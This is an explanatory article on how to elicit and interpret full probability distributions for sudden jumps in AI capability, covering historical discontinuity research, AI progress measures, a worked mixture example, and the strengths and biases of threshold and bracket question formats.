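# Eliciting full probability distributions for sudden AI capability jumps

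## What a capability jump is and why one number cannot describe it

Probability elicitation means asking people how likely they think different outcomes are and recording their answers as numbers that others can combine, act on and later check against events. People use it when data are scarce. Data are scarce in artificial intelligence (AI) because the field's record is short and many of the developments that governments and companies most want to know about have no precedent. Researchers therefore ask panels of specialists and practised forecasters how well the best AI system will do on a given test at the end of next year, or when a system will first pass a given threshold.

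Many respondents expect AI to keep improving at about its recent pace but also see some chance, perhaps one in ten, that it will leap far ahead. A single number cannot describe this belief, because a best guess leaves out the leap and an average falls between the two outcomes, matching neither. Describing the whole belief requires a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over all the possible values.

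Researchers can ask for a probability distribution in four ways. A threshold question asks for the probability that a quantity will pass a stated value by a stated date. A bracket question divides the possible values into ranges and asks for the probability of each. A quantile question fixes the probabilities and asks for the matching values, such as the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. A full-curve question has the forecaster shape or draw the distribution itself. The same person can give different probabilities of a capability jump under different formats. Whatever the format, the forecaster and the researcher must first agree on what would count as a jump.

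### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A capability jump occurs when a measured AI ability improves much more over some period than the previous trend predicts. Identifying one requires choosing a measure, a trend line, and how far a gain must exceed the trend to count.

AI Impacts, a research group, worked out a way of doing this for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a jump in years:

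size of jump = (gain since the last data point ÷ previous yearly rate) − years that actually passed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, it gives zero for a measure that stalls for a century and then makes up the lost ground at once.

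AI Impacts used this yardstick in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which aimed to find out whether AI was likely to advance abruptly. The group gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, looked for historical data, and fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the progress before each data point. It classed jumps of more than ten years as moderate and jumps of more than a hundred years as large. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly broke with an established trend, or whether the earlier data were so sparse or noisy that a surprise was to be expected.

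*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 38 trends, in which ten events produced large, robust jumps and another 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. Nuclear weapons are the starkest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times as effective. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until its range reached some 1,600 miles. Steady progress in speed and range therefore produced a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings.

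Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points in the average trend and occurred about once per thousand years of trend, yet they accounted for about 14% of all the progress. Jumps are awkward to forecast because a typical year has none, but they contribute too much to total progress to leave out.

These rates are probably too high for technology at large. AI Impacts searched for jumps, so Grace treats 32%, the share of trends with at least one large robust jump, as at best an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies. It estimates that perhaps four would survive closer study and cautions that even this estimate may be too high. The two AI-related trends in Grace's collection had no substantial jumps. Computer chess improved so evenly that a 2008 point four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph.

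The choice of trend line can also determine whether a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, and against a linear or exponential trend it came about 400 years early. But the warships used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which approaches infinity at a finite date. Against that curve, the ship was 11 to 13 years early.

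Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, someone who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards.

### Three measures of AI ability

The simplest measure of an AI system is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that the system gets right. Scores have a ceiling, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Near the ceiling, a much better system can score only slightly higher.

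A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It has no upper limit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series, which covers software tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours in April 2026. In May, METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, a gain of 1.6 hours, or about one doubling. A later rise from 16 hours to 32 would also be one doubling, but a gain of 16 hours. Steady doubling therefore looks like a series of ever larger jumps when plotted in hours, and a straight line when plotted in doublings.

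The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which models score higher for doing well on harder tests. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* calls the assumption that one number can capture a model's abilities "over-simplified", but the index allows comparisons over periods in which models max out individual benchmarks. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. For models without that feature, the rate is 6 points a year. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

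A model can be a jump on one measure and barely an improvement on another. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, solved 65.5% of the software-engineering tasks in the APEX-SWE benchmark, 20 points more than the next best model. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) calls this the benchmark's largest recorded gain between consecutive frontier releases. ProPakistani (2026) reported that the same model beat the previous best on the Epoch index by only one point, 161 to 160. Scores on that index also vary by field, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but was three points behind an older rival in software engineering.

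### Two models that ran ahead of trend in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the better documented case. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as a leap in the ability to attack software, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the claim on public evidence by merging about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drawing a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had seen no difference between the two models because they had compared an earlier version of Mythos or used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

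Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or building a working attack on a known flaw. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is much weaker. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen steeply. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports results that differ by test, with "continued improvement" on self-contained hacking puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

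The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that there was a break in trend. In *Claude Mythos #3* he argues that the model is about where one would expect, given the time that had passed and that developers could again make models bigger, although he grants that the renewed growth in size is itself "effectively a trend break". Whether there was a jump depends on what capability is plotted against, since there is one against time but may be none against model size. Time is the relevant axis for forecast questions because they nearly always name a date.

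Claude Fable 5.2 is a more general case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174 on the Epoch index in November, above both the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, and the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending the trend from the first few reasoning models in Epoch's series at 14 points a year gives 167 to 169 for that month, so Fable 5.2 was five to seven points above the trend, or four to six months ahead of it. That margin is modest for an index whose scores change (Lee's analysis, made while Astra still led, put Astra at 166), and Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is one data point. The higher score also did not make the model a substitute for a person, since none of the six models that Hong (2026) tested on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the standard that Epoch sets for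 an employee.

Leads of four to seven months would not count in AI Impacts' study, which used a threshold of ten years. That threshold makes little sense for a field moving as fast as AI, where even a one-year lead is very large. Ten years of progress at 14 points a year is 140 points. If the time horizon doubles every five points, a lead of that size would multiply it by more than 250 million.

### The running example

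Let X be the length, in hours of human working time, of the longest task that AI can complete at a fixed success rate at the end of next year. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.9 to progress following the trend, in which case X has a median of 4 hours, and probability 0.1 to a jump, in which case the median is 32 hours.

Within each branch X is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so X is as likely to fall below half the median as above twice the median. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5 in the trend branch and 0.7 in the jump branch, so about two-thirds of the trend branch lies between 2.4 and 6.6 hours, and about two-thirds of the jump branch lies between 16 and 64 hours.

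The numbers are invented, but not outlandish. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a level that Mythos Preview had nearly reached before the survey closed. The jump is a factor of eight, or three doublings. At five index points per doubling, that is 15 points, which puts AI about 13 months ahead of the trend of 14 points a year. Neither of the 2026 models was that far ahead.

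A distribution can be written down in several equivalent ways. The cumulative distribution gives, for each value x, the probability that the outcome is at or below it:

F(x) = P(X ≤ x)

For the example, with Φ standing for the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, this is

F(x) = 0.9 × Φ(ln(x/4) / 0.5) + 0.1 × Φ(ln(x/32) / 0.7)

The density is the slope of that curve, f(x) = F′(x). It is high where outcomes are likely, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them. In the example, the density has a tall peak a little above 3 hours and a long, low tail to the right. The tail is easy to overlook on a graph, although it holds a tenth of the probability.

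A quantile reads the cumulative distribution backwards. The quantile Q(p) is the value that the outcome has probability p of not exceeding:

F(Q(p)) = p

The 50% quantile is the median. In the example, almost none of the jump branch lies below 5 hours, so the 0.5 must come from the trend branch, which has a total weight of 0.9. The median is therefore the length at which Φ equals 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, which is 4.3 hours. The same reasoning puts the 75% quantile at 6.5 hours. The 95% quantile is 32 hours, the jump branch's own median, because practically all of the trend branch's 0.9 and half of the jump branch's 0.1 lie below it. The 90% quantile is 12.7 hours, which falls between the branches and is unlikely under either.

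The mean of a lognormal is its median times e raised to half the squared standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean is therefore 4.5 hours for the trend branch and 40.9 for the jump branch, so the overall mean is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 40.9, or about 8.2 hours. Each branch contributes about half of that mean, although the jump has only a tenth of the probability.

This is the behaviour of a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly, so that they dominate averages. (The tail is the part of a distribution that covers extreme outcomes, here the long tasks.) Formally, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

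e^(λx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every λ > 0

Every lognormal meets this condition, including the trend branch by itself, so the formal label is less informative than the amount of weight in the tail. The top 5% of outcomes account for 13% of the mean in the trend branch and 38% in the full example.

The table shows what happens to each summary, in hours, when only the chance of a jump changes.

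| Chance of a jump | Median | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 32 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 32 | 51 | 11.8 |

A forecaster who rules out a jump has a median of 4.0 hours, and another who gives it a one in five chance has a median of 4.7 hours. Anyone who asked them only for a best guess would conclude that they roughly agree.

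The mean responds much more strongly, but a jump and general optimism can raise it by the same amount. A third forecaster, who is sure that there will be no jump but expects a faster trend, with a median of 7.2 hours, also has a mean of 8.2 hours. This forecaster gives about a one in 700 chance of passing 32 hours, compared with 5% in the running example.

The mean also depends on the scale. In doublings from one hour, the two branches are centred on 2 and 5, so the mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 doublings, which is 4.9 hours rather than 8.2. Quantiles do not have this problem. The median in doublings, for example, converts to the median in hours.

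### Which decisions need the tail

Sometimes the median is enough. A team writing next year's benchmark wants tasks near the limit of what the best systems can do. Making the tasks an hour too long does about as much harm as making them an hour too short, and when each hour of error does the same harm in either direction, the median is the best value to plan for. The team can accept a one-in-ten chance of a leap that makes the benchmark useless.

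Now take a company that must decide how capable an attacker to defend against. Call the level d: its defences hold against AI systems that can carry out tasks of up to d hours. Each hour of unneeded protection costs one unit, and each hour of shortfall costs k units. Raising d by a little wastes money with probability F(d) and saves k times as much with probability 1 − F(d), so the company should keep raising it until the two balance, at

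F(d) = k / (k + 1)

With k = 1 this is the median, 4.3 hours. If a shortfall is three times as costly as an excess, the company should plan for the 75% quantile, 6.5 hours. If it is nine times as costly, the company should plan for 12.7 hours, and if it is nineteen times as costly, for 32 hours. Had the company ruled out a jump, that 32 would be 9.1. As the costs become more unequal, the plan depends more on the part of the distribution the forecaster knows least about.

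When a precaution is all or nothing, a single tail probability is enough to decide whether to take it. Epoch AI concluded in its review of Mythos that if similar capabilities became widely available, developers would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A faster patching process takes time to build, so a company has to commit to it before knowing whether the jump will come. Suppose the process prevents losses only if X passes 32 hours. In the running example, it is worth building if the loss it would prevent is more than 20 times its cost. If the forecast consisted only of the trend branch, the chance of passing 32 hours would be about one in 60,000, and hardly any loss would be large enough to justify the cost.

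## Yes-or-no questions about a threshold

The simplest way to ask about a capability jump is to pick a level and ask how likely AI is to pass it. For a threshold K, the answer is

P(X > K) = 1 − F(K)

This fixes the height of the forecaster's cumulative distribution at K and leaves the rest of the curve open.

In the running example, the chance that X passes 8 hours is 17%. The trend branch has a weight of 0.9 and passes 8 hours with probability 8.3%, so it contributes 7.5 percentage points. The jump branch has a weight of 0.1 and passes 8 hours with probability 98%, so it contributes 9.8 points. A reader who sees only "17%" can't tell that more than half of it comes from the jump branch.

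Someone with no jump in mind might give the same answer. Suppose a trend-only forecaster expects steady progress but is less sure of its pace, and uses a single lognormal distribution with a median of 4.3 hours and a standard deviation of 0.66 for the logarithm. This forecaster has the same median as the forecaster in the running example and also gives a 17% chance of passing 8 hours, but puts only about 0.1% above 32 hours, compared with 5% in the running example. On the trend-only forecast, the company considering a faster patching process should build it only if it would prevent a loss of more than about 850 times its cost, rather than 20 times.

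### Ladders of thresholds

A researcher can tell the two forecasters apart by asking the same question at several thresholds. This series of questions is called a threshold ladder, and each threshold is called a rung.

| Chance of passing | Running example | Trend-only forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 55% | 54% |
| 8 hours | 17% | 17% |
| 16 hours | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 32 hours | 5.0% | 0.12% |
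| 64 hours | 1.6% | 0.002% |

The forecasters' probabilities agree to within about a percentage point at 4 and 8 hours but differ by a factor of about 40 at 32 hours. A set of thresholds that covers only the levels most people expect would miss this difference, so some thresholds have to be well above those levels. The choice of thresholds can also affect the answers, because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever ranges they see, an effect called partition dependence.

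The probabilities on a ladder of thresholds must be monotone. Any outcome above 32 hours is also above 16, so passing 32 cannot be more likely than passing 16. The order reverses for dates. An event that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030, so the later date needs at least as high a probability.

Suppose a forecaster breaks the rule by giving 4% for passing 16 hours and 5% for passing 32. A bookmaker could sell them a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if X passes 32 hours, and buy a ticket from them for $4 that pays $100 if X passes 16. The forecaster is a dollar down at once and can't win it back. If X passes 32, both tickets pay and cancel out. If X ends up between 16 and 32, the forecaster owes another $100. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests language models for this error by eliciting probabilities for six nested events and counting a violation whenever a narrower event gets a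 higher probability than a wider one.

Inconsistent answers are also needlessly inaccurate. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that if no probability distribution could produce a set of answers, some consistent set scores better whatever happens. This holds for proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Here, changing both answers to 4.5% lowers the sum of the squared errors whether X passes both levels, only the lower one, or neither.

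Violations happen easily when people answer the questions for different thresholds on different days. They also happen easily when different people answer each question, since the group's medians can be inconsistent even if each person's own probabilities are consistent. Software can try to repair the violations afterwards. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) starts from an AI forecasting system's probabilities and written reasoning, adjusts the probabilities to fit constraints of this kind, and measures how far the adjusted probabilities still violate them. It is harder to establish whether the adjusted probabilities are closer to the truth, because nobody observes the true probabilities.

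Monotone answers can still be poor. The psychologist Barbara Mellers found that ordinary forecasters gave Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six, which leaves only one percentage point for the second three months. If the risk were constant, 40% over three months would imply 64% over six. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 15% and 24%, close to the 28% that a constant risk would imply. Ordinary forecasters seem to have judged how unstable the regime was and paid little attention to the deadline.

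### Ladders of dates

Many questions about AI concern whether something will happen before a given date. Unlike questions about a scheduled event, these can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline, which is a weakness.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, argue that this tempts impatient forecasters to overstate the chance of a "yes". Metaculus, a large forecasting site, awards reputation points soon after an outcome is known. A forecaster who prefers early rewards cares more about scoring well if the event happens early, and shades the forecast upwards. In the simplest version of their model, a forecaster who believes the probability is p reports

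G = (p + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

where e is the chance that the event happens early and r is how much more the forecaster values an early reward than a late one (0.1 means 10% more).

To test this, Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. They compared 775 questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When a forecast was 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% on the others. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' results across the two types of question.

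The overstatement is well supported, but impatience may not be the only cause. By the formula, a forecaster who believes 17.1% will report 25% only if they value early points at least 60% more than late ones, which is a large difference for points on a website. The neglect of deadlines that Mellers found, or a general tendency to overrate the chance of change, could produce a similar gap. Neither the balancing of topics nor the comparison within forecasters rules these out. The evidence is also mostly about subjects other than AI, which accounted for only 3% of the forecasts on questions that could resolve early.

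The same problem can affect a series of questions about rising thresholds. The record for the longest task AI can complete normally only rises, so if a system passes 32 hours in March, everyone already knows whether the record will be above 32 hours at the end of the year. An organiser could withhold the points until December, but an early success would still bring attention.

### Very small probabilities

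The answers to threshold questions far out in the tail are small probabilities, which are easy to distort. Some forecasting sites accept only whole percentages from 1% to 99%. On such a site, the trend-only forecaster has to answer 1% instead of 0.12% for 32 hours, and the 40-fold disagreement in the table shrinks to a factor of five. At 64 hours the answers would be 2% and 1%, even though the beliefs differ by a factor of more than 700.

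Rounding probabilities loses useful information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to measure the value of precision. Mellers, a co-author, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories made forecasts less accurate and discarded the beliefs of the best forecasters in particular. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

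A tiny probability can also be precise and badly wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument is much more likely to be flawed than the calculated risk is to occur, the calculation is little reassurance. The trend-only forecaster's 0.12% depends on the lognormal being the right curve. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it is the wrong curve, and that X has a 10% chance of passing 32 hours if it is. The overall chance of X passing 32 hours is then 0.98 × 0.12% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.3%, and most of that comes from the chance that the curve is wrong.

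The wording of the question can matter far more than either of these. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. They were largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the project with the institute. When asked for percentages, the public gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%).

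The institute then surveyed the same pool of respondents again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". The median for extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the medians from the percentage format.

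This shows that many respondents had no stable number in mind, but not which format gave more accurate answers. People who think in percentages may use 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely". In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. But the examples may have lowered the answers just as arbitrarily. When the institute removed the rarest example from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps meaning only that the risk was tiny.

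The follow-up also changed both the scale and the examples at once. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) suggests that both matter. In its three experiments, scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000" produced very different estimates, and the differences persisted when people saw comparison risks. Comparison risks reduced gross overestimates of rare events and changed estimates of more common ones less. If that carries over to AI, examples would affect a forecast of a 5% chance of a jump less than a forecast of one in a million.

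Forecasts of rare events with known frequencies can settle which format is better, but extinction forecasts cannot, because no one will be able to score them. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. So an example can raise an estimate as well as lower it, though one case does not show that examples usually help.

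In September 2024, Karger also described a large experiment on low probabilities, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. The experiment had forecasts from only a few hundred people by then, and the institute appears not to have published results since. The institute also had not tried the "1-in-X" format on superforecasters or experts. Their answers may shift less than the public's, because many had settled views beforehand, but they could still shift a lot, given a gap of nearly a millionfold.

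### How far beyond the threshold

Even an accurate answer about whether an outcome will pass a threshold doesn't tell us how far past it the outcome will go. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the superforecasting research, make this point in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguish bets with a yes-or-no payoff from the exposures people have in real life, where the gain or loss varies with the size of the event.

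Taleb took the argument further in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). He tells of a trader who expects the market to rise and nevertheless bets on a fall. The trader is consistent, because a fall is unlikely but would be very large. For a loss that grows in proportion to X, the expected loss from outcomes above a threshold K is

∫ x f(x) dx, taken from K to infinity

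Someone with only a threshold forecast might estimate K × P(X > K) instead. The true figure divided by this estimate is the average outcome above K, expressed as a multiple of K. For a bell curve, this multiple approaches 1 as K rises, so the estimate is nearly right for high thresholds. For a power law, where P(X > x) falls in proportion to x^(−α) with α above 1, it approaches α / (α − 1). At α = 1.15, Taleb's illustrative value, the average outcome above a high threshold is nearly eight times the threshold. Such a distribution has no typical "collapse" or "disaster", and Taleb compares a yes-or-no forecast of such an event to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill".

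The running example shows the effect without a power law. If the standard deviation of the logarithm in the jump branch doubles from 0.7 to 1.4, the chance of passing 32 hours stays at 5%, but the average outcome above 32 hours rises from 62 to 157 hours. The chance of passing 8 hours falls from 17% to 16%, while the overall mean rises from 8.2 to 12.6 hours. Someone who followed only the 8-hour question would conclude that the outlook had become slightly less extreme.

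Taleb has since called the superforecasters a "masquerade". He argues that forecasters pick yes-or-no outcomes because these are the predictable part of a heavy-tailed quantity, but that this part is also the least informative about risk. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that assessing tails was never the aim. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to short-range questions, and the organisers chose events they judged 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts.

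Tetlock and colleagues add that accuracy and caution are separate matters. In their rough illustration, ordinary forecasters who caught half of the events that happen would also raise false alarms in 31% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 16% for superforecasters. How many false alarms to tolerate is for policymakers to decide. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that preparing for the worst does not remove the need for probabilities, because society lacks the resources to guard against every frightening story and must choose among them by judging how likely they are.

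The two sides disagree less about tails than their tone suggests. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefit of their methods probably fades towards zero as events get rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly. A good record on questions in the 10% to 90% range is therefore weak evidence of skill at judging a 1% chance of a leap in AI, and even weaker evidence of skill at judging how large the leap would be. For tail risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend eliciting whole distributions and using scores such as the logarithmic one, which heavily penalizes forecasters who give a near-zero probability to an event that then happens.

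A ladder answers part of Taleb's objection. The average amount by which X exceeds 32 hours, counting zero when it falls short, equals the area under the curve P(X > x) to the right of 32. In the running example, this area is 1.5 hours. With rungs at 32, 64 and 128 hours, the part of the area between 32 and 128 must be between 0.7 and 2.6 hours, and more rungs would narrow that range. But no finite ladder limits the area beyond its top rung, which is why Taleb says that reproducing an open-ended exposure would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets.

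### Why forecasters still use them

The main attraction of a threshold question is that people can agree on whether AI passed the threshold, once the question's author has named the measure, the level, the success rate and the date. This made it possible to check forecasts about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad and on the Millennium Prize problems.

Question writers also find that yes-or-no questions are easier to reason about and draw more forecasters, who revise their answers more often. The Metaculus questions that Hoga and Lehmann studied averaged more than 200 forecasts each, enough to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. They found that calibration was almost perfect on fixed-date questions.

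A yes-or-no forecast is easy to revise because it is a single number. A 5% chance that AI will pass 32 hours is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If a new model's results are three times as likely in a world where AI will pass 32 hours as in one where it will not, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. To revise a full distribution, the forecaster has to make that comparison for every length of task.

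Yes-or-no questions also limit the influence of any one person. If one member of a panel of ten believes that X will average 10,000 hours, that belief adds 1,000 hours to the panel's average. The same person can raise the panel's average probability of passing 32 hours by at most ten percentage points. This protects the estimate from a wild guess, but it also reduces the influence of a panellist who has good reason to expect an enormous leap.

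## Questions divided into brackets

The ranges in a bracket question cover every possible outcome without overlapping, and the forecaster divides 100% among them. With boundaries at 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, the forecaster in the running example would put 45% below 4 hours, 37.8% between 4 and 8, 8.6% between 8 and 16, 3.6% between 16 and 32, and 5% above 32.

Adding up the brackets from the bottom gives the cumulative distribution at each boundary, so these answers contain the same information as a ladder of four threshold questions. They are also harder to get wrong, because as long as no entry is negative and the total is 100%, passing 32 hours can't come out more likely than passing 16. Any probability the forecaster gives to a jump also has to be taken from other brackets, which people answering separate threshold questions can forget.

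The weakness is that the researcher chooses the ranges. A poor choice can keep forecasters from expressing what they believe, and even a reasonable one can change their answers.

### The open top bracket

The highest bracket usually has no upper limit, so the answer doesn't show how far above the bracket's lower limit the forecaster thinks the outcome might be. In the running example, the bracket above 32 hours holds 5% of the probability but contributes 3.1 of the 8.2 hours in the mean, because the outcomes in it average 62 hours. A researcher who knows only the 5% has to assume an average. *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) treats an open bracket as twice as wide as its neighbour, which here would mean 32 to 64 hours, with a midpoint of 48. *Households’ Probabilistic Inflation Expectations in High-Inflation Regimes* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues,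 2023) treats it as equally wide, which would give a midpoint of 40. Both midpoints are below the forecaster's average of 62, and neither would change if the forecaster thought a jump could go much further.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, ran into this problem in 2022. Its monthly household survey has ten brackets for inflation, centred on zero, with "12% or higher" at the top. Before February 2022, respondents gave the top bracket an average probability of 2% to 4%. By September, when inflation had reached 8.6%, they gave it more than 11%, and the survey could not show whether they had inflation of 13% or 30% in mind.

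In June of that year, Becker and colleagues gave 1,376 randomly chosen respondents a scale shifted up by four points, so that the top bracket began at 16%, while 1,355 others kept the old scale. The top bracket received 2.8% on the new scale and 7.9% on the old one. Averages calculated from the new brackets also correlated better with respondents' own best guesses (0.63 instead of 0.46).

AI progress can outgrow a question's brackets faster than inflation did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a three-week survey in spring 2026. If its top bracket had been "more than 3 hours", the record time horizon would have entered that bracket before the survey closed.

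### The pull towards equal shares

Partition dependence affects the answers even when the scale covers everything a forecaster might want to say. A simple model treats each answer as a compromise between what the forecaster believes and an equal share for every bracket. For K brackets,

judged probability = w × (1/K) + (1 − w) × belief

where w is the weight on equal shares. With w = 0.2, an illustrative value, and five brackets, every bracket starts with 4% and the forecaster's beliefs determine the other 80%.

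| Bracket | Belief | Answer with w = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 4 hours | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Above 32 hours | 5.0% | 8.0% |

Now suppose the researcher merges the two brackets between 8 and 32 hours and splits the top one at 64. There are still five brackets, but two of them lie above 32 hours, so the forecaster's answer for passing 32 becomes 2 × 4% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%, even though their belief is still 5%. If the company knew that belief, it would build the faster patching process for a loss of more than 20 times the cost. If it used the forecaster's answers instead, the threshold would be 12.5 times the cost with the first scale and about 8 times with the second.

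The pull distorts small probabilities most. On the first scale, the trend-only forecaster's probability of passing 32 hours would rise from 0.12% to 4.1%, and the disagreement between the two forecasters would shrink from a factor of 40 to a factor of two.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) showed that wording alone can produce this pull, without visible brackets. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, they asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two outcomes, hotter or not. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across 94 people and three such questions, 49% of answers to the second wording gave the probability that would result if every outcome on the longer list were equally likely (1/7 in the Sunday example), compared with 19% of answers to the first.

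The wording still affected people's answers when they had relevant information. Participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and learned that the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants. Their median estimate of her chance of being hired was 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with the other wording. In a test with money at stake, people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a particular share rose more that day than the other 29 in the Dow Jones index. The bet was chosen by 23% of people given the two-outcome wording and 11% of those given the other wording.

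These were small experiments, and a larger replication had more mixed results. Ding and Feldman's preregistered study, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, gave the same kinds of question to 603 Americans. The median estimate of the job applicant's chance was 70% with the two-outcome wording and 50% with the other wording. The main weather question also produced the expected difference, with medians of 24% and 15%. A question about a sports league passed one statistical test and failed another. Wording made no reliable difference to estimates of the chance that one share would outperform the other 29, and the small difference in the choice between bets (21% and 24%) was the opposite of what was predicted.

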